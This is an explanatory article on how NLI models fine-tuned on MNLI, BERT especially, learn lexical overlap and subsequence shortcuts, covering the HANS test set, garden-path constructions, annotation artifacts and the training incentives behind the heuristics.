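# Subsequence and lexical overlap heuristics in fine-tuned language models

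## What are the lexical overlap and subsequence heuristics?

The lexical overlap and subsequence heuristics are shortcuts that language models acquire when researchers train them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic answers "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. A model that follows the subsequence heuristic answers "yes" whenever the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. Both rules are usually right on ordinary data, but they fail on pairs like "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced". The second sentence repeats the last three words of the first, but it was the senator who danced.

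### The task, the data and the idea of a shortcut

In natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair *entailment*, *contradiction* or *neutral*. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, *contradiction* if it must then be false, and *neutral* if it could be either.

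Most of the models discussed here learned the task from the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten sources of written and spoken American English, including government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Given "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11", a worker wrote the entailed sentence "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11". For "I am a lacto-vegetarian", the neutral sentence was "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The entailed sentence repeats almost all of its premise, while the neutral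 one shares only the word "I" with its premise. MNLI's training set contains 392,702 pairs of a premise and a written sentence.

Many models are pretrained before they are trained on this data. BERT, a language model from Google, was pretrained on a very large body of text to fill in hidden words and to classify whether one sentence came after another. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples of a single task, here MNLI, and adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. This process rewards a correct label regardless of how the model arrived at it.

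That indifference makes shortcuts possible. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on in-distribution tests, whose examples come from the same source as the training data, but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, whose examples differ from it systematically. For example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position rather than appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, since the moons were smaller.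 In-distribution scores could not have distinguished either rule from the intended one.

MNLI has a partial safeguard of this sort. Half of its ten genres appear only in the development and test sets, so researchers can score a model separately on genres that appear in the training data ("matched") and genres that don't ("mismatched"). But crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres by the same procedure, so their habits in the training data will probably also appear in the mismatched test set. To expose a shortcut that relies on such a habit, researchers need to construct sentences specifically to test for it.

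### Three nested rules

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with HANS, a test set of sentence pairs made from templates. HANS targets three heuristics: lexical overlap, subsequence, and the narrower constituent heuristic. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the words of the premise are $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and the words of the hypothesis are $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Each heuristic is a condition under which a model answers "entailment".

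| Heuristic | Condition | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Every $h_i$ equals some $p_j$, in any order | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | For some fixed $k$, $h_i = p_{k+i}$ for every $i$ from 1 to $n$ | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The judges heard the actors resigned" → "The judges heard the actors" |
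| Constituent | The hypothesis is a run of this kind, and exactly one complete subtree of the premise's parse tree covers it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

A parse tree shows how a sentence is built from nested phrases. Each complete subtree is a constituent, which is a whole phrase or clause. The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of its words. The subsequence heuristic is in turn a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic because any such run contains only words from the premise.

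The nesting makes it harder to tell which heuristic a model uses. A model that ignores word order and checks only for shared words will get every example in the last column wrong, including the two that appear to test runs and phrases. Failure on a subsequence example could therefore come from either the subsequence heuristic or this cruder rule. McCoy and colleagues made sure that no lexical overlap example was also a subsequence example, and that no subsequence example was also a constituent example, so that a narrower heuristic would be less likely to explain failures on examples meant to test a broader one.

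In the NLI literature, a subsequence is an unbroken run of words. Computer scientists usually call that a "substring" and use "subsequence" for a sequence that keeps the order of the original but may skip elements, so that "ace" is a subsequence of "abcde". The hypothesis "The banker saw the actor" is a subsequence of "The banker near the judge saw the actor" by the computer science definition, but McCoy and colleagues classify the pair as lexical overlap because it skips the words "near the judge".

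None of the three rules is a complete method for NLI, because they apply only when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Most MNLI hypotheses contain at least one new word, so a model that follows the rules must handle those pairs in some other way. The term "heuristic" describes a pattern in a model's answers, which can be strong or weak, and does not imply that the network contains the rule as a separate component. Subsequence bias is a model's measured tendency to give the answers that the subsequence heuristic predicts.

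The heuristics also concern only whether one sentence entails another. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, non-entailment, because the distinction between them was often unclear for its sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which points to "neutral". But people told that the judge helped the actor tend to assume that the actor did not help the judge, so the label could also be "contradiction".

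### Why deletion usually preserves truth

Leaving detail out of a sentence usually makes it a weaker claim, which is true whenever the original is. If "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" is true, so is "Tourists helped the lawyer", which only drops the requirement that the tourists were angry. The same applies to joined clauses: "Roses are red, and violets are blue" implies that violets are blue. This example comes from McCoy and Linzen's pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (2018), which described the subsequence heuristic before HANS existed.

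HANS contains five constructions in which the subsequence heuristic gives the correct answer. One removes an adjective, and another removes one of two joined subjects, as when "The actor and the professor mentioned the lawyer" becomes "The professor mentioned the lawyer". Two more remove a phrase or clause attached to the object, as when "The authors supported the judges in front of the doctor" becomes "The authors supported the judges". The last removes the object, as when "The author read the book" becomes "The author read".

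Crowdworkers seem to have relied on the same fact. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) examined SNLI, the 2015 Stanford corpus whose collection method MNLI copied. They found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. The three labels are about equally common, so although few SNLI pairs meet the lexical overlap condition, roughly 96% of those that do are entailments. MNLI showed a similar trend.

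Even when the hypothesis only deletes words from the premise, assuming that it follows is still a guess. Removing the first word of "No tourists helped the lawyer" reverses the claim. Removing an object can change what the verb means. In one MNLI example, the premise is that "top Enron executives were free to exercise their stock options" and the hypothesis is that they "were free to exercise", which sounds like physical exercise. The constituent examples go wrong for a related reason. In "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", the clause "the actor slept" is grammatical on its own, but the speaker only supposes it, so a model that ignores "if" wrongly treats the clause as asserted.

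### Where the cut crosses the structure

The subsequence failures in HANS have another source, which is that adjacent words can belong to different phrases. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the phrase "near the lawyer" describes the senator, and the senator is also the subject of "danced". The subsequence "the lawyer danced" is a well-formed sentence, but it does not follow from the premise.

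McCoy and colleagues wrote templates for five constructions in which this happens. Three are garden-path sentences, which psycholinguists have studied since the 1970s because readers commit early to one analysis and then reach a word that rules it out.

In the NP/S construction, a verb such as "heard" can take either a noun phrase (NP) or a whole sentence (S) as its complement. In "The judges heard the actors resigned", the complement is the sentence "the actors resigned", and "the actors" is the subject of that sentence, not the object of "heard". The judges learned of the resignation but may never have heard the actors. The subsequence heuristic nevertheless accepts "The judges heard the actors", the run of words before "resigned". The gap in meaning is wider with "believe". In McCoy and Linzen's example "Alice believes Mary is lying", the run "Alice believes Mary" is close to the opposite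 of what anyone would conclude. Inserting "that" after the first verb removes the ambiguity for a reader and also breaks up the run.

The NP/Z construction (Z stands for "zero complement") depends on verbs whose object is optional. In "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", "presented" has no object and ends its clause, and "the professors" is the subject of "advised". The subsequence heuristic still predicts that the sentence entails "The actors presented the professors". HANS omits the comma after "presented" that would mark the clause boundary, but the comma would make no difference to a model that compares words and ignores punctuation.

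Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, discuss the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and the question of whether the man hunted the deer. Their answer is "not necessarily". The correct label can feel harsh because a reader may reasonably suspect that he did, but entailment requires the sentence to guarantee it, and this one does not.

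People also misread sentences of this family. Amouyal and colleagues showed them to native English speakers one word at a time, then asked a question about each. Participants answered 95.4% of the simple questions correctly (did the deer run into the woods?) but only 37.0% of the misleading ones (did the man hunt the deer?), where "no" counted as correct. Their accuracy depended more on how plausible the noun was as an object of the verb than on the sentence structure. For plausible nouns, reordering the clauses to "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" removed the string "the man hunted the deer", but the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Readers were drawing on what they know about men, hunting and deer, so their errors don't show that they used the subsequence heuristic. Such knowledge is little help on HANS, because nearly any noun in its vocabulary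 could plausibly do nearly anything to any other.

The third garden-path type is the main-verb/reduced-relative ambiguity (MV/RR). A relative clause describes a noun, as in "the senators who were paid in the office", and dropping "who were" leaves a reduced relative clause. This creates an ambiguity because "paid" is both the past tense of "pay" and its passive participle. In "The senators paid in the office danced", somebody paid the senators, and "danced" is the main verb. A model that follows the heuristic takes the words before "danced" as a sentence and accepts "The senators paid in the office", in which the senators do the paying. Restoring "who were" removes the ambiguity, as does using a verb whose two forms differ, such as "threw" and "thrown".

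In reading data from 2,000 people described in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026), the words that resolve the MV/RR ambiguity took over 300 milliseconds longer to read than the same words after "who was". MV/RR is the hardest of the three types for people, followed by NP/Z and then NP/S, according to *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026). A model like BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so it never has to choose a reading before the decisive word arrives. These sentences are useful for testing such a model because they contain a run of words that could pass for a sentence.

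In the other two constructions, the misleading run of words comes at the end of the premise, so a person reading from left to right has little reason to be misled. One attaches a prepositional phrase to the subject, as in "the senator near the lawyer" or McCoy and Linzen's "The book on the table is blue", where the heuristic leads to the wrong conclusion that the table is blue. The noun next to the verb is part of a phrase that describes the subject, so it is not the verb's subject.

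The other construction attaches a relative clause to the subject. In "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", the secretary saw the actor, and the senator is the object of "admired". A model using the heuristic accepts "The senator saw the actor" because those words appear consecutively at the end of the sentence. The modifiers in both constructions cause no error when they attach to the object instead. "The artists avoided the senators that thanked the tourists" does entail "The artists avoided the senators", because dropping the end of the sentence removes the whole relative clause. A model has to know what a relative clause attaches to, since the clause's presence alone doesn't show whether a run of words is entailed.

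Researchers who study human reading use the term "local coherence" for a similar run of words, one that could be a clause by itself but that the grammar of the full sentence rules out. Paape, Vasishth and Engbert (2021), in *Does Local Coherence Lead to Targeted Regressions and Illusions of Grammaticality?*, give the example "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee by the opposing team", which tempts readers to take "the player tossed a frisbee" as a clause, although the opposing team tossed it. In their eye-tracking experiment with German sentences, local coherence disturbed reading as soon as it appeared, but they found no indication that it led people to accept ungrammatical sentences as grammatical. Their readers noticed the clause without adopting it as an analysis of the whole sentence, whereas a model with a strong subsequence bias predicts that the clause is true.

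### Shortcuts that do not depend on overlap

NLI models also learn other shortcuts, two of which are easy to confuse with word overlap. One is to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier without the premises. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and 52 to 54% of MNLI, where always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Crowdworkers had left clues in their wording, such as vague, general words in entailed sentences and clauses of purpose or cause in neutral ones. Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). A hypothesis-only model gives "The lawyer danced" the same label after every premise, whereas the overlap heuristics compare the hypothesis with the premise.

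The other shortcut is to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. Workers who had to write a false sentence often added "not" or "never" to a true one. The association is strong enough that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the top contradiction cues in a hypothesis-only model that *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes. This shortcut pushes a model away from "entailment", while the overlap heuristics push it towards that label. When both apply to the same pair, the result can look as if the model understood the sentences.

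McCoy and Linzen tested five models on 88 NP/S pairs, and the best got 24% right. Most of the correct answers came on premises such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance", which contains a negation word that the hypothesis, "They heard the tapes", does not. The negation has no bearing on whether anyone heard the tapes. When the researchers removed the negation words, no model scored above 3%. A model that correctly answers a pair on which one heuristic fails may therefore be using another heuristic.

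### The same idea in paraphrase detection

Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, which amounts to entailment in both directions. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic labels two sentences as paraphrases if they use the same words. This usually works, but it fails on "Can a lawyer sue a doctor?" and "Can a doctor sue a lawyer?", which share every word but differ in meaning. The subsequence heuristic applies less well to this task, because deleting words loses information even when the shorter sentence is still true. For example, "Tourists helped the lawyer" follows from "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" but does not paraphrase it. Research on paraphrase models has therefore concentrated on word order. Models are usually trained on QQP, a collection of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, and tested on PAWS, whose pairs have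 high word overlap but are only sometimes paraphrases.

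## How badly do fine-tuned models fail when the heuristic gives the wrong answer?

Models tested in 2018 and 2019 failed almost completely. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test set but only 4% on sentence pairs for which the subsequence heuristic gives the wrong answer, where guessing would have scored about 50%. Later work has confirmed the pattern for BERT. It is less clear what the failure means, because the test sentences came from templates and a model's answers do not directly show how it reached them.

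### The 2018 pilot

McCoy and Linzen's pilot, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, used only the NP/S construction, as in "The judges heard the actors resigned". To rule out unfamiliar material as a cause of errors, they assembled each premise from pieces of MNLI's training set. The subject had to appear there as the subject of the main verb, the next noun phrase as that verb's object, and the embedded clause somewhere in the corpus. One premise was "The Knights believed the story was awful", with the hypothesis "The Knights believed the story". They made 200 pairs using the verbs "heard", "believed", "felt" and "claimed", and showed each pair to three crowdworkers. They kept the 88 for which two workers agreed that the example made sense and that the premise did not entail the hypothesis.

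All five models were bidirectional LSTMs, a type of network that predates the transformer and processes a sentence word by word in both directions. They differed in what the researchers trained the sentence encoder to do before training a classifier on MNLI.

| Encoder's earlier training | MNLI | NP/S pairs | NP/S pairs without negation words |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, on MNLI itself | 75% | 8% | 1% |
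| Labelling words with grammatical categories | 67% | 17% | 3% |
| Generating images from captions | 61% | 24% | 3% |
| Language modelling | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| None (random weights) | 73% | 3% | 1% |

Most of the correct answers in the table came from the negation shortcut, on pairs such as "The young American believed the statistician is not involved" and "The young American believed the statistician". Deleting "not" changes neither the grammar nor the correct label, since the American still holds a belief about the statistician's involvement and may not believe the statistician at all. A model that had worked out the role of "the statistician" would therefore have given the same answer to both versions, but the image-caption model went from about 21 correct pairs to about 3 when "not" was deleted. Without the last column, the table would suggest that some of these models had partly learned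 the construction. For example, the model trained on grammatical categories beat three of the others, as it might if knowledge of grammar helped.

The pilot covered only one construction. Its models also all read sentences in sequence, so McCoy and Linzen could not tell whether the heuristic came from the NLI task, sequential processing, or both.

### Building HANS

HANS covers many more constructions. For each of the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template is a pair of sentence patterns with slots for words. For example, "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and "The [noun 2] [verb]" can produce "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in total.

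Templates let McCoy and colleagues control the vocabulary. A model might reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, without comparing it with the premise. To prevent this, they started from a vocabulary in which every noun could plausibly be the subject of every verb and the object of every transitive verb. Where a template needed more words, they checked the additions by hand.

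They also used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each of the relevant patterns. The pair "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" and "The doctor believed the lawyer" would be an unfair test for a model trained only on examples in which "believed" takes a noun as its object.

To score three-label models on two labels, McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest score and then merged "neutral" and "contradiction". Adding the scores of those two labels first would have made little difference, because the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on a single label. Merging the labels before training also gave similar results, with BERT scoring 2% instead of 4% on heuristic-inconsistent subsequence pairs.

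### Four models compared

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, each with a different way of representing a sentence. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis without any information about their order. ESIM reads the words in sequence with a bidirectional LSTM. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse tree supplied with each sentence. BERT, a transformer, was the only one of the four pretrained on a large body of text.

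| Model | MNLI | Heuristic right: lexical overlap | Heuristic right: subsequence | Heuristic right: constituent | Heuristic wrong: lexical overlap | Heuristic wrong: subsequence | Heuristic wrong: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (bag of words) | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (sequential) | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (tree-based) | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
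| BERT (transformer) | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

DA did not represent word order, so it could not distinguish pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". ESIM had access to word order but scored almost the same as DA, so access was evidently not enough to make a model use it.

SPINN had the lowest MNLI score of the four models and the highest score on heuristic-inconsistent subsequences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the parse tree helped. "The lawyer danced" is not a phrase in the tree for "The senator near the lawyer danced", so SPINN never combines the misleading words into a unit, whereas a sequential model processes them as neighbours.

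SPINN scored 6% and BERT 4%, with only one trained model of each kind, which is weak support for this account. The models trained on merged labels provide stronger support, since SPINN scored 14% on these subsequences, BERT 2%, ESIM 1% and DA 0%. But SPINN's advantage in the main experiment was uneven. It scored 11% on NP/Z sentences and 9% on NP/S sentences but 0% when a prepositional phrase followed the subject, as in the senator example, although the tree separates the misleading words there too. SPINN got 94% of these subsequence pairs wrong even though the parses it received for HANS were generally correct. Since a model that follows the tree also fails, sequential processing cannot be the only cause, which settles part of the question from the pilot.

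BERT's accuracy varied widely between constructions, which its averages don't show. Among the subsequence pairs, it scored 10% on NP/Z, 6% on prepositional phrases after the subject, 2% on NP/S, 1% on relative clauses after the subject and 0% on reduced relatives. The constituent pairs varied more. BERT correctly rejected about half of the clauses that followed "if" or "unless" and accepted nearly all of those that followed words like "because", so it had learned something about how these words affect entailment. But it scored 0% when the hypothesis was the main clause of an "unless" sentence, such as "The doctors helped the bankers" from "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors helped the bankers".

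These scores are easier to interpret beside the scores on matching constructions where the answer is "entailment". BERT's best result on lexical overlap was 39%, on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". But it also rejected 23% of the pairs with "and" in which the hypothesis did follow, so some of that 39% may reflect a general tendency to reject such sentences. With passives, BERT showed no sign of distinguishing valid hypotheses from invalid ones. It accepted every pair like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", as well as every pair in which the hypothesis reversed who did what to whom.

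### Why 4% is more informative than 50%

To get 96% of the 5,000 heuristic-inconsistent pairs wrong, a model has to respond in the same way to something that nearly all of them share, and by design the premise contains the hypothesis in these pairs. A score of 50% would have been hard to interpret, because it could have come from unfamiliar words, confusing sentences, or answers that depended on something unrelated to the label, none of which explains a score of 4%.

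Chance accuracy on non-entailed pairs is arguably higher than 50%, which makes the result more extreme. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) points out that a random model with three output labels favors "non-entailment" because two of the labels count as that answer. If it picked each label equally often, it would get about 67% of the non-entailed pairs right and 33% of the entailed ones.

A model that answered "entailment" to every input would also score 100% on one half of HANS and 0% on the other. But that model would be right on only about a third of MNLI pairs, whereas BERT gives varied and mostly correct answers on ordinary data like MNLI. BERT's answers are almost constant on HANS, where every pair meets the lexical overlap condition.

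In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) built a model specifically to capture word overlap, and it identified none of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. BERT's 4% on subsequences is close to that, while its 16% on the other two heuristics shows that it usually followed them, but not always.

A single accuracy for the whole of HANS hides this pattern, because a model that follows the heuristics perfectly gets exactly half of the pairs right. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI three times and obtained an average of about 52% on HANS. A model can score close to 50% without guessing. The six BERT scores in the table above average only slightly more, about 55%, but they are far from what a guessing model would produce.

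### Are the sentences too hard?

Some HANS sentences are difficult for people, so McCoy and colleagues collected human judgments. They divided the dataset into 114 categories by template and key word and took 20 examples from each. They then recruited 200 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each judged 57 examples and ten control pairs in which the hypothesis either repeated or negated the premise. They excluded the 105 workers who missed any control. The remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy. Three linguists who did not know the project judged one example from each category and averaged 97%.

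The linguists' score shows that the labels are sound and that a careful reader can work them out. The crowdworkers' score shows that HANS is harder than MNLI, on which Nangia and Bowman measured a score of 92% in the same population. It probably also overstates how well the average crowdworker would do, because the people McCoy and colleagues excluded had spent less than half as long on each example as those they kept (4.2 seconds, compared with 8.9).

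The models' errors nearly all go in one direction, so difficulty does not explain them. The crowdworkers got 75% of the entailed pairs right and 77% of the non-entailed ones. If they had relied on word overlap, they would have done much better on the entailed pairs, as BERT did. The human figures are averages over all thirty templates, so people may still lean towards "entailment" on particular constructions, and earlier experiments on garden-path sentences suggest that they sometimes do. Even so, the human results show nothing like a gap of 99% to 4%. BERT scored 100% on both the entailed and non-entailed pairs after McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to its training data, so it was capable of learning to classify the sentences correctly.

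### Are the templates to blame?

A more serious objection is that HANS tests unfamiliar grammar as well as word overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that this is unavoidable. Two pairs with complete word overlap but different labels must differ in some other feature, and a model has to understand that feature to get both right. In HANS, that feature is often a construction that is rare in MNLI, such as a passive or an adverb like "probably". A low score could come from the unfamiliar construction as much as from reliance on overlap.

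One study compared HANS with natural examples, using the pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise. BERT got 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs right in HANS but 82.5% in the natural set. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of almost the same design pretrained on about ten times as much text, got 56.2% right in HANS and 93.6% in the natural set. The problem therefore looks much more serious on HANS than on natural examples.

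The natural set is an easier test for reasons besides familiar grammar. Its hypotheses can include a word that is not in the premise, and that word may determine the label. Negation can also determine it. McCoy and colleagues found that in about half of the MNLI training pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, the premise contains a negation word that is missing from the hypothesis. As the pilot showed, a model can get such pairs right with another shortcut. Even on the natural set, BERT did 13.9 percentage points better on entailed pairs (96.4%) than on non-entailed ones, as expected if it relied on the heuristic.

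Unfamiliar grammar also doesn't explain why the errors are so one-sided. A model that could not interpret passives might answer at random or choose "neutral" for all of them, but BERT chose "entailment" every time, whether or not it was right. Both explanations are probably partly true, and BERT falls back on word overlap when it meets a construction whose effect on inference it has not learned. If so, the 4% figure accurately describes how BERT handles these constructions, but it is a poor estimate of how often BERT goes wrong on ordinary text.

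Templates cause a statistical problem as well. Examples from one template are so alike that a model tends to get them all right or all wrong together, as Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, showed by fine-tuning models ten times with different random seeds. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a model gets example $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ examples, the variance of accuracy between runs is

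$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j).$$

The variance in accuracy between runs is the sum of two terms. The first is the variance that would remain if each example changed independently of the others, and the second comes from examples that change together. For BERT on HANS, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.51 percentage points, but the first term alone would have produced only 0.10. On MNLI, the figures were 0.24 and 0.18. Based on these rounded figures, accuracy on the 30,000 HANS pairs varied between runs about as much as it would on 130 independent pairs.

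McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* and found large differences between runs on HANS. This makes small differences in the earlier 2019 comparison, such as SPINN's 6% against BERT's 4%, less reliable, because McCoy and colleagues reported only one trained model of each type. The main finding, that fine-tuned models usually fail when the heuristic gives the wrong answer, is safer. BERT averaged 61.6% on HANS in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, and if a model with that average accepted every entailed pair, it would get only about 23% of the non-entailed pairs right. Zhou and colleagues consider HANS a good evaluation tool as long as researchers know about the instability and report several runs.

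### Does the model use the rule?

McCoy and colleagues described their models' behaviour as consistent with the heuristics, which is a weaker claim than saying the models use them. Besides overlap, HANS pairs share other features, such as short sentences, a small vocabulary and a repetitive style, and any of these might in principle have led the models to answer "entailment". A direct test would change the overlap in a pair without changing the correct label, and check whether the model's answer changes.

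Ravuru and Srivastava ran a test of this kind on MNLI pairs. They had a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any sentence pair, and kept ten that were reliably associated with a label. Three of the ten were versions of lexical overlap, associated with entailment. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite pairs to remove a given pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. They ran the pattern's program to confirm that the pattern was gone and used Qwen3-32B to check that the relation was unchanged. In a manual audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their correct label.

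A pattern counted as one that the classifier exploits if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated label. Nine of the ten patterns, including every version of lexical overlap, met this criterion for BERT in all three training runs. The exception combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. BERT did not rely on that pattern even though it was strongly correlated with contradiction in the data, so a correlation in the training set does not guarantee that a model will exploit it.

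The experiment shows that BERT's answers on natural sentences depend on overlap, but it doesn't measure exactly how much. Rewriting a sentence to remove overlap also changes its other properties, and when several patterns occurred together, the rewrite usually removed them all. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

Some dependence on overlap is also legitimate. Joshi and colleagues give the example "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the doctor". If "the teacher" replaces "the actor" in the hypothesis, the overlap falls and the entailment no longer holds. Any competent reader notices whether the words match, but it is a mistake to treat matching words as sufficient for entailment. HANS tests for that mistake by keeping every word of the hypothesis in the premise while varying the label.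 The rewrites show that overlap influences BERT's answers, and HANS shows that in many constructions overlap alone is enough for BERT to answer "entailment".

RoBERTa shows why both the rewriting test and HANS are necessary. All three overlap patterns also passed the rewriting test for the base-sized RoBERTa, but the model averaged 74.5% on HANS, about 22 points above BERT in the same experiments. A model's predictions can depend on overlap without being determined by it as much as BERT's are.

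The 2019 scores therefore apply to the particular models tested. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned against presenting the failures of older systems as limits of current ones. He examined ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT.

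## Why does fine-tuning teach the heuristic?

In MNLI's training set, the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right label more than 2,000 times and the wrong one only 261 times, so fine-tuning hardly penalises a model for following it. Pretraining probably contributes too, because it seems to make overlap easier to use than the grammar that BERT also encodes. BERT starts to follow word overlap after a few dozen training examples, often even when researchers balance those examples to make overlap a poor guide to the label.

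### Fourteen counterexamples

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues found the pairs in MNLI's training set that meet its condition and counted how often it gives the right label. The counts are nested, as the heuristics are, so the 1,274 pairs that support the subsequence heuristic include the 1,004 that support the constituent heuristic. The three types are separate in HANS, so the last two rows of this table give the broader counts minus the narrower ones.

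| Pairs in MNLI's training set | Supporting | Contradicting | Share contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap (all) | 2,158 | 261 | 10.8% |
| Subsequence (all) | 1,274 | 72 | 5.3% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 5.5% |
| Lexical overlap but not subsequence | 884 | 189 | 17.6% |
| Subsequence but not constituent | 270 | 14 | 4.9% |

The last row contains the kind of pair that HANS uses to test the subsequence heuristic. Only 14 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs contradict the heuristic in this way, while 270 support it. MNLI has more counterexamples of the other two types, with 189 for lexical overlap alone and 58 for constituents. BERT's average accuracies over the 100 runs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* follow the same order, although three types are too few to prove a connection.

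A rough calculation from these counts, which McCoy and colleagues do not make themselves, shows how little a model gains by learning the 14 exceptions. Fine-tuning lowers the average loss, which for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The unit is the nat. Suppose that a model cannot tell the 14 counterexamples from the 270 supporting pairs, and treat non-entailment as a single label. The model's best option is to predict the base rate, giving "entailment" a probability of 270/284, or about 95%, on every pair. Its average loss on the 284 pairs is then

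$$-\frac{270}{284}\ln\frac{270}{284}-\frac{14}{284}\ln\frac{14}{284}\approx 0.196 \text{ nats}.$$

A model that identified every exception with certainty would reduce this to zero and save about 56 nats in total. Spread over the whole training set, that lowers the mean loss by

$$\frac{284\times 0.196}{392{,}702}\approx 0.00014 \text{ nats}.$$

For comparison, a model that gives the three labels equal probability has a loss of about 1.1 nats on every pair.

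The result does not depend much on the assumption about base rates. If a model gave "entailment" a probability of 99.9% on all 284 pairs, learning the exceptions would reduce its loss by more, but still only by about 0.00025 nats. Learning all 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic would reduce the loss by about 0.0021 nats, calculated by the original method.

The calculation leaves out any benefit from using grammar on other pairs. Working out who did what to whom presumably helps with many MNLI examples that contain new words, so the total incentive to use grammar is larger than calculated here. But a model could use grammar on those pairs and still accept any hypothesis that the premise contains. It could also save the 0.00014 nats by memorising 14 sentence pairs, which would not help it on HANS.

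### What crowdworkers write

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that crowdsourcing generally produces few counterexamples, because MNLI covers several genres and the shortage is unlikely to come from just one. The writing task makes this plausible. A worker who needs a true sentence can delete part of the premise. The easy way to write a false one is to change a word or add "not", and the easy way to write a neutral one is to add a detail the premise does not mention. The edits for false and neutral sentences usually introduce a word missing from the premise, so the pair no longer meets the condition for any of the three heuristics.

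Writing a counterexample like those in HANS takes more effort. The premise, which the worker does not control, must already contain a misleading run of words. The worker must then notice that run and choose it over a simpler edit. A few such pairs exist. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", which swaps the two roles. In another, the premise mentions a column arguing that liberal education reform has been an unmitigated failure, and the hypothesis states the columnist's opinion as a fact.

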